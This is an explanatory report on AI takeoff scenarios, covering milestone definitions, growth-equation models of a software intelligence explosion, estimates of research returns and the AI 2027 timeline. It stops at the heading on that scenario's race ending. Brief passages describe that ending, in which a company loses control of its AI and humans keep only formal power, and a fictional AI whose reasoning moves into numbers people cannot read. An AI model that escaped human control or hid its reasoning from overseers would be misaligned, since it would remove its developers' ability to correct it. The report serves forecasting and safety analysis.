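# AI takeoff scenarios: from automated research to escape velocity, and what a good outcome would look like

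## What takeoff scenarios are and the stages they describe

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly matching human experts to far exceeding them. A takeoff scenario is a dated, step-by-step account of how that could happen, usually through AI systems that do AI research and so speed up the development of their successors. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. It follows a fictional American company as its AI progresses from helping programmers to outperforming people at every mental task. In the scenario, this endpoint comes about a year after coding is automated.

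Experts disagree about whether any such takeoff will happen. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop of company researchers, officials, academics and forecasters. The participants reached no consensus on whether AI progress was more likely to accelerate or level off, but they broadly agreed that an extreme acceleration was possible and that preparation should start now.

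### Scenarios, forecasts and recommendations

A scenario is one story out of many possible ones. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, said in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP that the team wanted it "as plausible as possible while containing the level of detail that we had". Every added detail makes the whole story less likely. The team had to give their fictional AIs some specific goal, for example, and Lifland recalled putting the odds of the one they chose at perhaps 10% or 20%. He also explained that choosing the most likely outcome for each month can make a scenario less realistic. If there is a 3% chance each month of some wild event, a writer using this method will produce three years without one, although the chance of at least one in that time is about two in three. A realistic scenario therefore needs a few surprises, even though each particular surprise will probably turn out wrong.

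A probability forecast estimates how likely different outcomes are but doesn't describe who does what before they happen. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), for example, Lifland gave a 10% chance that AI would take over all coding at a leading company by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 90% chance by 2085.

Recommendations concern what people should do, and they often appear alongside forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) put a 35–65% chance on AI that can automate all white-collar work arriving before 2028. In the same post, they called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They assumed no large deliberate slowdown in their forecast, so if companies took the advice, such AI could fail to arrive by 2028 without the forecast having been wrong.

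Some scenarios are recommendations in story form, such as the same group's later *AI 2040: Plan A*, which sets out a negotiated delay. *AI 2027* is mostly a prediction, but it has two endings. In the one its authors thought more likely, the company races on and loses control of its AI. In the other, it slows down for a few months and aligns the AI, meaning that the system ends up with the aims its developers intend. Lifland told AXRP that the team also tried to write a good ending that didn't depend on a few months being enough, but couldn't find one that seemed realistic, a problem they might have missed if they had only assigned probabilities.

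Committing to dates, actors and causes also lets other people dispute a scenario and later check it against events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's early numbers with events and found progress running at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, a figure raised to about 75% in July. At 65%, the takeoff that the story places in 2027 would stretch from late 2027 to mid-2029. This comparison covers only the run-up to takeoff, and a scenario can be nearly right about test scores in 2025 but wrong about the explosion that follows. Lifland said one reason for writing a story was that it feels more pressing than an abstract argument, but it would feel that way whether or not the argument was sound, so its appeal to readers is not evidence that the scenario is right.

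### Good's argument

The idea behind these scenarios dates from 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

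Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) spells out a step that Good left implicit, which is that the process has to repeat, with each system building a more capable one. This is the weakest part of the argument, because Good gave no reason to think that the gains stay large from one round to the next and did not discuss how long a round takes (the generation time). If each improvement were half the size of the one before, the machines would keep improving forever, but their total gain would never reach twice the first improvement. The philosopher David Chalmers proposed a premise in 2010 that would give a reason to expect the gains to stay large. His "proportionality thesis" holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems (quoted in Cunningham's survey of the field's vocabulary, *Definitions of Recursive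 Self-Improvement*, 2026). Whether this is true of AI research is an empirical question.

### How developers build a modern model

Good's machine beats people at everything, whereas present-day scenarios start with an AI that is good specifically at building AI.

A modern model is a very large neural network, in effect a set of numbers that training adjusts. *Liberty by Design* (Fisher, 2025) describes two kinds of training. The model first learns from most of the internet. It then attempts tasks repeatedly and gets feedback on how well it did, a method called reinforcement learning. The developers don't need to know how to solve the tasks, only how to score an attempt.

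Much of an AI lab's research goes into better algorithms, which determine how a neural network is structured and trained. Theory seldom shows which algorithm is best, so researchers train small models with and without a proposed change and compare them. These experiments need the same scarce chips as the final training run. A company with a thousand good ideas but only enough chips to test fifty cannot speed up its research just by coming up with more ideas.

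Forecasters combine chips and algorithms into "effective compute", which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. A company that gets four times as many chips and finds an algorithm that needs a third of the computation for the same result has twelve times the effective compute. AI researchers could improve algorithmic efficiency quickly because algorithms are software, whereas more chips require factories and electricity.

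Toner and colleagues divide the human work in AI research into two jobs. Research engineers write the code for experiments, keep them from crashing, fix bugs and put together data. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas get computing power. In most scenarios, AI takes over the engineering first. Companies also have to raise money, hire people and manage hardware, and automating the research would not by itself automate those tasks.

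### From coding help to superintelligence

The names and tests below come mainly from the AI Futures Project, whose terms many other writers have picked up.

At the stage of coding help, people run the research and set the tasks, while AI does some of the engineering. The laboratory still needs its engineers. Toner and colleagues quote an example from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. When a system fails, its security engineers give Claude the error records and trace the problem in a third of the 10 to 15 minutes it used to take. This stage is well advanced. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) cites Anthropic's May 2026 report that Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged. That figure covers only the writing of code, and people may still have decided what to build and checked the result.

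The usual measure of progress through this stage is the time horizon, which the research organisation METR introduced. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The model itself may need far less time. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) traces the time horizon from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022, through 40 minutes in 2024, to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November public models reached up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

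The figure also depends on the kind of task. Compared with METR's task set, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the horizon around 20 times longer on software tasks with easily checked results, and a third to half as long on tasks picked at random from AI companies' internal work. So a model with a 27-hour horizon may succeed less than half the time on some kinds of 27-hour tasks.

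According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), an Automated Coder (AC) exists when a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. A scientist could give such a system a paragraph describing a new training method. The system would write the code, run it on thousands of chips, fix anything that broke overnight and return the results. The scientist would then decide what to try next.

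The test requires only that losing the human engineers would hurt less than losing the AI, so the engineers can still be useful. Cunningham quotes a scale from the researcher Ajeya Cotra that distinguishes three such conditions: "adequacy", when machines can just barely manage without people; "parity", when removing the AIs would slow the work more than removing the humans; and "supremacy", when removing the humans would speed it up. The Automated Coder is a parity milestone. In the AI Futures Project's computer model, it has to match the company's whole human coding staff working without AI, while using at most 5% of the company's computing power.

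A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) differs from an Automated Coder in having research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments and ideas are worth pursuing. Lifland and colleagues place the threshold roughly where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. If a small training run gave a strange result and the staff could think of fifty follow-ups, the system would pick the three most worth that month's computing power, and might work out that a popular project should stop. Taste matters so much because a shortage of computing power soon limits what coding ability alone can achieve. Once experiments take almost no effort to write, progress depends on running the right ones.

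Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It could, for example, plan a drug trial and analyse the data better than the leading specialists. The AI Futures Project imagines placing such a system in the present day with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. To qualify, it should then be able to fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, though not necessarily all at once. The definition excludes physical work. The step from the previous stage to this one is uncertain, because a system could be excellent at AI research and mediocre at law. The group describes its own conversion from research ability to general ability as very rough.

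Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. It might replace the whole method of training neural networks with one that human researchers could check only in fragments. The AI Futures Project counts an AI as "much better" if its lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional. For research skill, it measures these leads in standard deviations. If a company's top researcher is three standard deviations above the median, a superintelligent researcher would be nine above it. No human population has anyone near that level, so nobody knows what it would look like in practice.

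All of these tests are thought experiments. No company will dismiss its engineers to learn whether it has an Automated Coder, so well-informed people may disagree for months about whether one exists. Time horizons are of limited help because it is unclear how long a horizon full coding automation requires. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, wrote in the 2025 account of the AI Futures Project's model that he did not know whether it needed a horizon of one month at 80% reliability or one of a hundred years.

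Reaching one stage does not guarantee reaching the next. In the group's simulations, AI sometimes advances from Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligence within months, but sometimes the intelligence explosion stalls until more chips are available.

### What counts as recursive self-improvement

People often call AI that contributes to better AI recursive self-improvement (RSI), but they use the term for very different things. Two METR researchers, in a note on a paper they coauthored, found that people agree only that it refers to feedback from what models can do to how models improve. Some, including Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, count any such feedback. Nathan Lambert reserves the term for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic use it for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously.

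Whether RSI has already happened depends on the definition. On the loosest definition, it began years ago. Forethought's examples include an AI system that found a more efficient way to multiply matrices in 2022. Favaro and Clark use a strict definition, and wrote in June 2026 that "we are not there yet". Cunningham records that Clark also recognises a "prosaic" RSI, in which productivity gains at AI laboratories compound without any system having to work alone.

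The word "self", which Salvaggio criticizes, is also ambiguous. The forum post *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* distinguishes "easy RSI", in which AIs replace human researchers and develop other, better AIs, from "hard RSI", in which a system rebuilds itself and keeps its memories and goals. Scenarios such as *AI 2027* require only easy RSI.

From here on, RSI means AI systems helping to build better AI systems, whether or not progress accelerates as a result. RSI in this sense is clearly under way, but people disagree about how strong the feedback is. The METR researchers came to much the same view, and they dropped RSI as a technical term and asked instead whether the feedback is enough for "self-sustaining acceleration".

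### Three meanings of "escape velocity"

"Escape velocity" is an even looser term. It comes from rocketry, where a craft that has reached escape velocity needs no more thrust to get away from a planet. In AI, it can refer to progress that accelerates by itself, research that no longer needs humans, or a point after which humans cannot change course. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the last two as separate things to forecast: the time until humans are functionally out of the loop in AI research, and the time until a "Point of No Return".

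Progress can slow down even after AIs take over research from humans. Suppose a company replaces its last human researchers in January 2029. Its AIs work faster and in greater numbers, and they double the efficiency of its software in four months, where people used to take a year. Good ideas then become harder to find, so the next doubling takes six months and the one after it nine. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) treats the handover to AI and the acceleration of progress as separate questions. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, also writing for Forethought, weigh the feedback from ever better AI researchers against the diminishing returns that come from making the easiest improvements first.

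Suppose that a rival keeps a hundred scientists who approve every large experiment. Each new AI does more of the work between approvals, and with the same staff and the same chips the doublings take twelve months, then eight, then five. Progress accelerates by itself even though people are still involved. The reading guide *Superintelligence 6* explains that Nick Bostrom used an older term, "crossover", for the level at which most of the input to further improvement comes from the AI itself. A company can pass that level while its progress speeds up or while it slows down, so crossover would not settle which company was ahead in this kind of acceleration.

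The point of no return depends on other factors, such as whether people can still switch the AI systems off. The first company's owners may be able to do so for years after the last researcher leaves. A country may have passed that point earlier if its army and power grid already run on AI systems that nobody can safely remove. In the racing ending of *AI 2027*, people still formally approve decisions in 2030 but have little real power over them.

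This report uses "escape velocity" to mean self-sustaining acceleration, in which each AI-made improvement brings the next one sooner without added human effort or computing power. The term does not refer here to full automation of research or to the point of no return. The comparison with rockets is imperfect, because a rocket coasting at escape velocity keeps slowing down. When better algorithms alone drive the acceleration, on a roughly fixed stock of chips, it is called a software intelligence explosion.

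## When AI progress would sustain itself: the mathematics of the threshold

AI-run research speeds up only if AI researchers improve faster than further improvements get harder to find. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson imagine an AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same chips can run two such AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months to write them. If the one after that takes eighteen, the four AIs then running need four and a half months, and progress is slowing down. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, it arrives after a month and a half, and later doublings come faster still. Progress accelerates if each doubling of efficiency takes less than twice as much research as the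 one before.

### The growth equation

The general form of this condition comes from economics. In 1995 Charles Jones proposed an equation for how research improves technology. Applied to AI software, it reads:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is software efficiency, the amount of AI work that one chip can do, and dA/dt is the speed at which A rises. L is the amount of research labour, and δ (delta) is a constant for how productive that labour is.

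The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort and is at most 1. If λ is 0.8, doubling the number of researchers raises their combined output by a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.74, because some of them do the same work or get in each other's way. The other exponent, β (beta), measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A:

growth rate of A = δ · L^λ · A^(−β)

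If β is 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate a given staff can achieve to about 71% of what it was. A constant number of human researchers would therefore make ever slower progress. Jones argued that technology has kept growing anyway because the population has grown too.

AI changes where the labour comes from. Once AI does all the research, the amount of labour is the number of chips, C, multiplied by the work each chip can do, so L = C · A. Putting this into the equation gives:

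dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

growth rate of A = δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

With a fixed stock of chips, A is the only thing on the right-hand side that changes. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves, and progress accelerates by itself. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls. If they are equal, growth is exponential, and every doubling takes the same time.

This condition has two equivalent forms. Eth and Davidson use the returns to research, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. When effort grows steadily, this equals λ/β. Toby Ord, in Forethought's paper on the dynamics of intelligence explosions, uses the exponent 1+λ−β. Progress accelerates if either number is above 1, and both are above 1 exactly when λ exceeds β. Both papers call their number r, but the values usually differ. With λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, the returns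 to research are 1.6 and Ord's exponent is 1.3.

The equation treats thinking as the only input to research, although experiments also need chips. It also assumes that AI workers become more numerous but not smarter. Ord regards it as something of a lower bound because AI could also do research that raises its own intelligence.

### A worked example

Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes six months, about the pace Eth and Davidson estimate for software progress under human researchers. Let λ be 0.8 and β be 0.5. When efficiency doubles, the chips do twice as much research, which multiplies the growth rate by 1.74. Ideas have also become harder to find, which multiplies it by 0.71. Together these make growth 1.23 times as fast, so the next doubling takes 81% as long.

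The first four doublings then take 6, 4.9, 4.0 and 3.2 months. After ten doublings, which take 28 months, the software is about a thousand times as efficient. Because each doubling takes 0.812 times as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, 6 / (1 − 0.812), or about 32 months. At that point, efficiency in the equation becomes infinite.

If we swap the two values, so that λ is 0.5 and β is 0.8, the first four doublings take 6, 7.4, 9.1 and 11.2 months, and a thousandfold improvement takes about 15 years.

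The number of chips affects how fast progress is in both cases, but not whether it accelerates. In the first case, starting with twice as many chips would make every doubling 1.74 times as fast and cut the 32 months to 18. In the second, it would also shorten every doubling, but each would still take 23% longer than the last.

The returns to research, λ/β, determine which side of the threshold a system is on, but how quickly the doubling times change depends on the difference, λ − β. If λ were 0.4 and β were 0.25, the returns would still be 1.6, but the doublings would take 6, 5.4, 4.9 and 4.4 months.

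Progress below the threshold can also be fast for a while. Eth and Davidson consider a case where the returns are 0.7 and full automation has already cut the first doubling to one month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress fizzles out because each doubling takes longer than the last, but the software still becomes about 30 times as efficient in a little under a year.

### What the data show about the returns

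Before AI takes over software research, researchers can estimate the returns to research effort by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human effort has grown. This assumes that AI researchers would face the same diminishing returns as people.

The research group Epoch AI produced most of the available estimates. The table combines the estimates in Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* with figures that Eth and Davidson report.

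| Field | Returns to research | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 (standard error 0.15) | Gains in playing strength from updates to the Stockfish program, and the number of tests of proposed changes |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | An average rate of improvement, and the number of authors publishing in the field |
| Computer vision | 1.4 (5th to 95th percentile: 0.8–2.4) | The same, for the computing power needed for training |
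| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | The same, for the amount of training data needed |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | An average rate of improvement, and the number of authors |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 | 28% a year in efficiency, against about 7% a year in programming jobs and computer science degrees |
| The whole US economy | 0.25–0.32 | Economy-wide productivity and research effort |

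Most of the software estimates are above 1, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. For vision, reinforcement learning, linear programming and logic solvers, Epoch AI had only one data point per field, an average growth rate. None of its results is statistically distinguishable from 1. Some also measure the wrong kind of efficiency. The equation depends on how much compute a trained AI takes to run, because that determines how many AI researchers fit on the chips, but the vision estimate measures the compute used in training.

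Epoch AI gives most weight to chess, which has the best data and an estimate slightly below the threshold. Eth and Davidson give more weight to vision, which is closer to modern AI and has an estimate above the threshold. Both choices are defensible, so the data do little to settle whether AI progress would sustain itself.

Eth and Davidson then use judgement to raise the figures by up to a factor of two, because different kinds of software improvement multiply each other, and perhaps another factor of two, because efficiency figures miss new abilities. This gives returns of about 1 to 4. But past software gains came while the stock of chips was growing quickly, and progress may depend on that growth. For a fixed stock of chips, they therefore lower their best guess to between about 0.5 and 2. In their simplified version, which ignores duplicated effort, each doubling takes twice as long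 as the last if returns are 0.5, and 71% as long if returns are 2.

*The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) concludes that the evidence for returns above 1 is suggestive but highly uncertain, and that the models themselves may be wrong. It recommends targeted experiments over further analysis of old data.

### Faster than exponential, but without the infinity

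Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes AI capability will become infinite on some date. The equation could still be accurate over a large range of capabilities before some limit applies, just as an exponential curve can describe the early spread of an epidemic well even though there are eventually no more people to infect. One such limit is the best possible algorithm for a given chip, because the returns to research must fall to zero as software approaches it.

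The worked example becomes implausible before it reaches any such ceiling. Its twentieth doubling takes three and a half days. The equation assumes that every improvement immediately speeds up the search for the next, but developers need time to build and train a new model.

In August 2026, Ord examined what happens when the equations include this generation time. If every round of the loop takes three months, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. Capability therefore stays finite at every date, however large the gains become, so its curve has no vertical asymptote. The same is true if rounds get shorter but never fall below some minimum, such as one day.

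For an asymptote, generation times have to shrink towards zero fast enough that their total is finite. If generations last 1 month, then 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, infinitely many of them fit into two months, whereas if they last 1 month, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total grows without limit and there is no asymptote. When generation times do shrink fast enough, adding the same amount of capability each generation is sufficient.

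Ord illustrates this with a model that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. AI systems take over the work of doubling computer speeds, and they run on the faster computers that result. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year and the third six months, so infinitely many doublings happen within four years. This requires the time per doubling to keep halving, which no real chip factory could manage for long.

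This version of the worked example adds a three-month training cycle, with λ at 0.8 and β at 0.5. The same AI does the research throughout each cycle. At the end, its accumulated discoveries all go into a successor, which starts the next cycle. The table shows software efficiency as a multiple of its starting level.

| Time since the start | Improvements take effect at once | Improvements take effect every three months |
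|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| 24 months | 100 | 29 |
| 30 months | 11,000 | 140 |
| 36 months | No value (infinity at 32 months) | 1,500 |

When each training cycle takes a fixed time, efficiency still grows faster than exponentially, but it remains finite at every date. The first cycle multiplies efficiency by about 1.3 and the twelfth by almost 4. In models where improvements take effect at once, this kind of growth occurs only in a narrow set of cases. Ord shows that it is the normal form of accelerating growth once each cycle takes a minimum time.

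The gain per cycle might have a limit as well. If no cycle could more than double efficiency, the example would settle into a doubling every three months, which is ordinary exponential growth at a much faster rate. Ord thinks a course like this is quite plausible, with progress accelerating while automation shortens the cycles, continuing at a steady machine-driven rate once the cycles can't get any shorter, and then leveling off near some ceiling.

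Eth and Davidson also considered training time and expect it to delay an explosion rather than prevent one. If researchers made training 30 times as efficient, for example, they could use part of the gain to train three times faster and the rest to build a system ten times larger. This is compatible with Ord's argument, since cutting a three-month cycle to one month would speed up progress enormously without leading to infinity. Ord also warns that AI could be dangerous without continuing acceleration, because a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year.

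His argument does imply a limit on what observers could learn from early measurements. If an index of AI capability grew by 10%, 20% and then 30% in successive months, its growth would be faster than exponential, but continuing that pattern would not make the index infinite in a finite time. Measurements over a short period can provide evidence for or against continued acceleration, but they cannot establish how it will end.

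### A reproduction number for AI research

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes the threshold in a way that resembles the reproduction number of an epidemic. An infection spreads if each case causes more than one new case. In Burtsev's model, a small gain in AI research ability grows from one development cycle to the next if

R = χ · a / σ

is greater than 1. The symbol a stands for how much a gain in ability would raise later research productivity if nothing got in the way. The fraction of this benefit that actually reaches the next system is χ (chi), which lies between 0 and 1. Slow human review, failed tests and a shortage of chips all reduce it. Finally, σ (sigma) is the rate at which further progress gets harder.

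The standard equation is the special case in which capability is the logarithm of A. Then a equals λ and σ equals β, so the worked example has an R of 1.6 when the whole benefit gets through. If only half of it does, R is 0.8 and gains die away. A company could therefore have AI good enough for self-sustaining acceleration and still fall short because of how it runs its research. It could also cross the threshold by fixing its review process, without a better model.

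As in the worked example, extra chips or staff can speed up progress without changing R. And when R is only slightly above 1, the amplification is hard to distinguish from an ordinary good year. The speed of progress is therefore poor evidence of whether a company has crossed the threshold. The length of the development cycle also limits how fast a gain can grow. With an R of 1.6 and a three-month cycle, a gain can grow by at most 60% per quarter, however much computing power the company has.

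A period of amplification can also end. As researchers exhaust a given approach to AI, σ rises until R falls below 1, though a new approach could start another period. In Burtsev's baseline simulation, AI doesn't help with research, human-level AI arrives after 24 years, and superintelligence arrives after 96. Weak feedback that never reaches the threshold still brings superintelligence forward by about 22 years. The strongest feedback he simulates shrinks the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence from 72 years to less than six months. These figures aren't forecasts, because Burtsev chose the strength of the feedback for illustration and nobody has measured it.

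Burtsev also extends the model to several laboratories that learn from one another. Suppose two companies each have an R of 0.8 on their own, and each gains 0.3 from the other's advances through published papers, shared tools or staff who change jobs. Their joint R is 1.1, so the industry has crossed the threshold although neither company has done so on its own. A regulator that examined each company separately would miss this.

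### An attempt to calibrate the threshold

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate how close the industry is to the threshold now, while people still do part of the research. Their condition is met when the product of three quantities exceeds 1: the returns to research, the effect of better software on AI capability, and the effect of greater capability on the amount of research that gets done.

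For the first, they estimate that software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, which gives returns of 1. To measure capability, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Past results suggest that doubling software efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. With returns of 1, progress accelerates only if each doubling of efficiency more than doubles research effort, so each point must increase research effort by more than about 15%.

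The actual figure appears to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At the time, estimates of how much more productive AI makes staff (labour uplift) were not clearly above zero. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold uplift, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger.

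This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the returns are 1. If they were about 1.8, within the range for computer vision, 9% per point would be enough. Other errors probably run in the opposite direction. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. Labour is also only one input to research, so a fourfold labour uplift means less than four times as much research. The two METR researchers among the authors call the calibration "very loose and meant to be a first draft" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The 9% is an average since early 2025, so the effect of the newest models could be larger.

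Cunningham and colleagues also explain how acceleration could start and then stop. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and that AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's compute to zero, training would still need half as much compute as before, so overall efficiency could at most double. The result would be a brief growth spurt. They consider such spurts likely, because AI makes faster progress on problems where it can easily check the answers.

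For the same reason, AI might get better at improving algorithms faster than it gets better at most other work. For example, an AI could become very good at making training cheaper but improve slowly at running a business. Research ability could then cross the threshold without a matching acceleration in the wider economy. A breakthrough in how AI learns, however, might spread the gains to other kinds of work.

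### From software to chips and factories

The analysis so far has assumed a fixed stock of chips. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) considers what happens when AI also improves the hardware it runs on, and distinguishes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, training data and the other parts of AI development that don't involve chips. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC, which leads to better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build the factories, run them and obtain the raw materials, which leads to more chips.

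They expect AI to take over the software loop first, then chip design, then production. Software work is entirely digital, and AI companies can themselves generate all the data needed to automate it. Chip design depends on specialist knowledge that experts at other companies pass on to apprentices. Production requires advanced robots.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance of acceleration from this loop alone | Chance when combined with earlier loops | Possible gain in effective compute before physical limits |
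|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a leading model | 50% | – | 10 trillion times |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and make enough new chips | 65% | 75% | A further million times |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | 80% | 90% | A further 100,000 times, or more with solar power from space |

The hardware loops matter most if software improvements alone can't sustain the pace. In the swapped example, with λ at 0.5 and β at 0.8, each doubling of software efficiency took 23% longer than the one before. If AI also increased the stock of chips by about 52% during each doubling, the pace would hold steady. If it added more chips, progress would accelerate. This would still count as self-sustaining, because the AI systems themselves would supply the extra computing power.

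The 50% chance for software reflects uncertainty about returns, for which Davidson and colleagues cite a later estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The case for chip technology is stronger, since each doubling of research inputs has historically produced five doublings of computing power per dollar. But those inputs included laboratories and equipment as well as people's thinking, so AI that supplied only the thinking would achieve less. The argument for production is that twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, and any improvement in the robots takes the returns above 1. This argument assumes that raw materials don't become too scarce. All the percentages are the authors' own judgements and leave out obstacles such as regulation and war.

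Revenue could create another feedback loop before robots do. Cunningham and colleagues point out that better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI better. They think this effect is already visible at individual companies. It could help accelerate AI progress even while AI's effect on the whole economy remained small.

An explosion that needed new hardware would probably be less sudden than one driven by software alone, because each round would take longer. It would also involve different countries. Davidson and colleagues think a software explosion would most likely begin in the United States and would concentrate power among the owners of AI chips and algorithms. If progress also required better chips, suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would share that power. An explosion that depended on building factories quickly could favour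 China and the Gulf states, which have strong industry and looser rules.

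## The case for a takeoff within a few years

People who expect a takeoff soon think that AI will learn to do AI research without human help, and that a company with such AI will make years of progress in months. *AI 2027* is still their most detailed account, although its authors have changed their dates several times since publication. In November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano made similar forecasts.

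### *AI 2027* up to superintelligence

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues wrote the scenario *AI 2027* (2025) one period at a time, and when they reached an ending they scrapped the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had written a shorter scenario in 2021 that correctly predicted sweeping controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million.

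OpenBrain, the company in the story, concentrates on building AI for AI research. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, has far fewer chips. The story gives a research speed-up for most stages. A speed-up of 3 means that OpenBrain's algorithms improve as much in one week as they would in three weeks without AI. This figure includes the time experiments take to run, so it is much lower than the labour uplift.

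| Date | Stage | Research speed-up | What drives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | AI writes much of the code but needs careful management |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | Every researcher manages a team of AIs that are almost as good as top engineers |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, a "superhuman coder" | 4 | 200,000 copies take over the coding |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 after more training | 10 | AIs run most of the research, and only the best human researchers still add anything |
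| August 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 25 | AIs match or beat people at every research task |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | 300,000 copies, each better than any human researcher, think 50 times as fast as people |
| November 2027 | Agent-5, a "superintelligent AI researcher" | None given | Agent-4 works out how its own network functions and redesigns it |
| December 2027 | Superintelligence | None given | Agent-5 extends its lead from AI research to everything else |

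Agent-2 is nearly as good as the best people at building and running experiments, but its research taste only matches that of a 25th-percentile scientist at OpenBrain. In February, Chinese spies steal its weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. From then on, the American government treats AI as an arms race.

Thousands of Agent-2 copies then make two breakthroughs that lead to Agent-3. One lets the AI reason in long lists of numbers instead of words. This could carry more than a thousand times as much information from one step of its thinking to the next, but people can no longer read its reasoning. The other is a training method called iterated distillation and amplification. The company lets a model spend a long time on a problem, perhaps with many copies working together, and keeps the best answers. It then trains a new model to reach those answers quickly, and repeats the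 process with the new model. DeepMind's AlphaGo became superhuman at the board game Go this way.

The 200,000 copies of Agent-3 do as much coding as 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. But they make research only four times as fast as it would be without AI, because they still have to wait for experiments and choose them well. OpenBrain therefore trains Agent-3 in research taste. A thousand copies get a few hundred chips and a research problem, and are scored on how impressive their results are. By June, removing all the human researchers would slow the work by half.

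The shortage of chips still slows Agent-4's research considerably. Its 300,000 copies, working at 50 times human speed, think as much in a year as 15 million people would, but research goes only 50 times as fast.

*AI 2027* dates each step by estimating how long it would take with only people improving the software, then shortening that time to account for the expected help from AI. If the speed-ups rise steadily between the dates in the table, the five months from superhuman coder to Superhuman AI Researcher would bring between four and five years of ordinary algorithmic progress, and the next three months would bring more than eleven years of it.

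These figures cover algorithms only. The scenario attributes about half of normal AI progress to algorithms and half to more computing power, which keeps growing at its usual rate. When algorithms improve ten times as fast in June, AI as a whole therefore improves only about five times as fast. A very large speed-up also could not last. If research at its normal speed would reach its limits in five to ten years, research at 100 times that speed would reach them in 18 to 37 days.

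The authors were more confident in the story up to the end of 2026, where they mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. For 2027, they had to guess how much AI would speed up its own development. They thought the progress they describe for that year could happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

### The race ending

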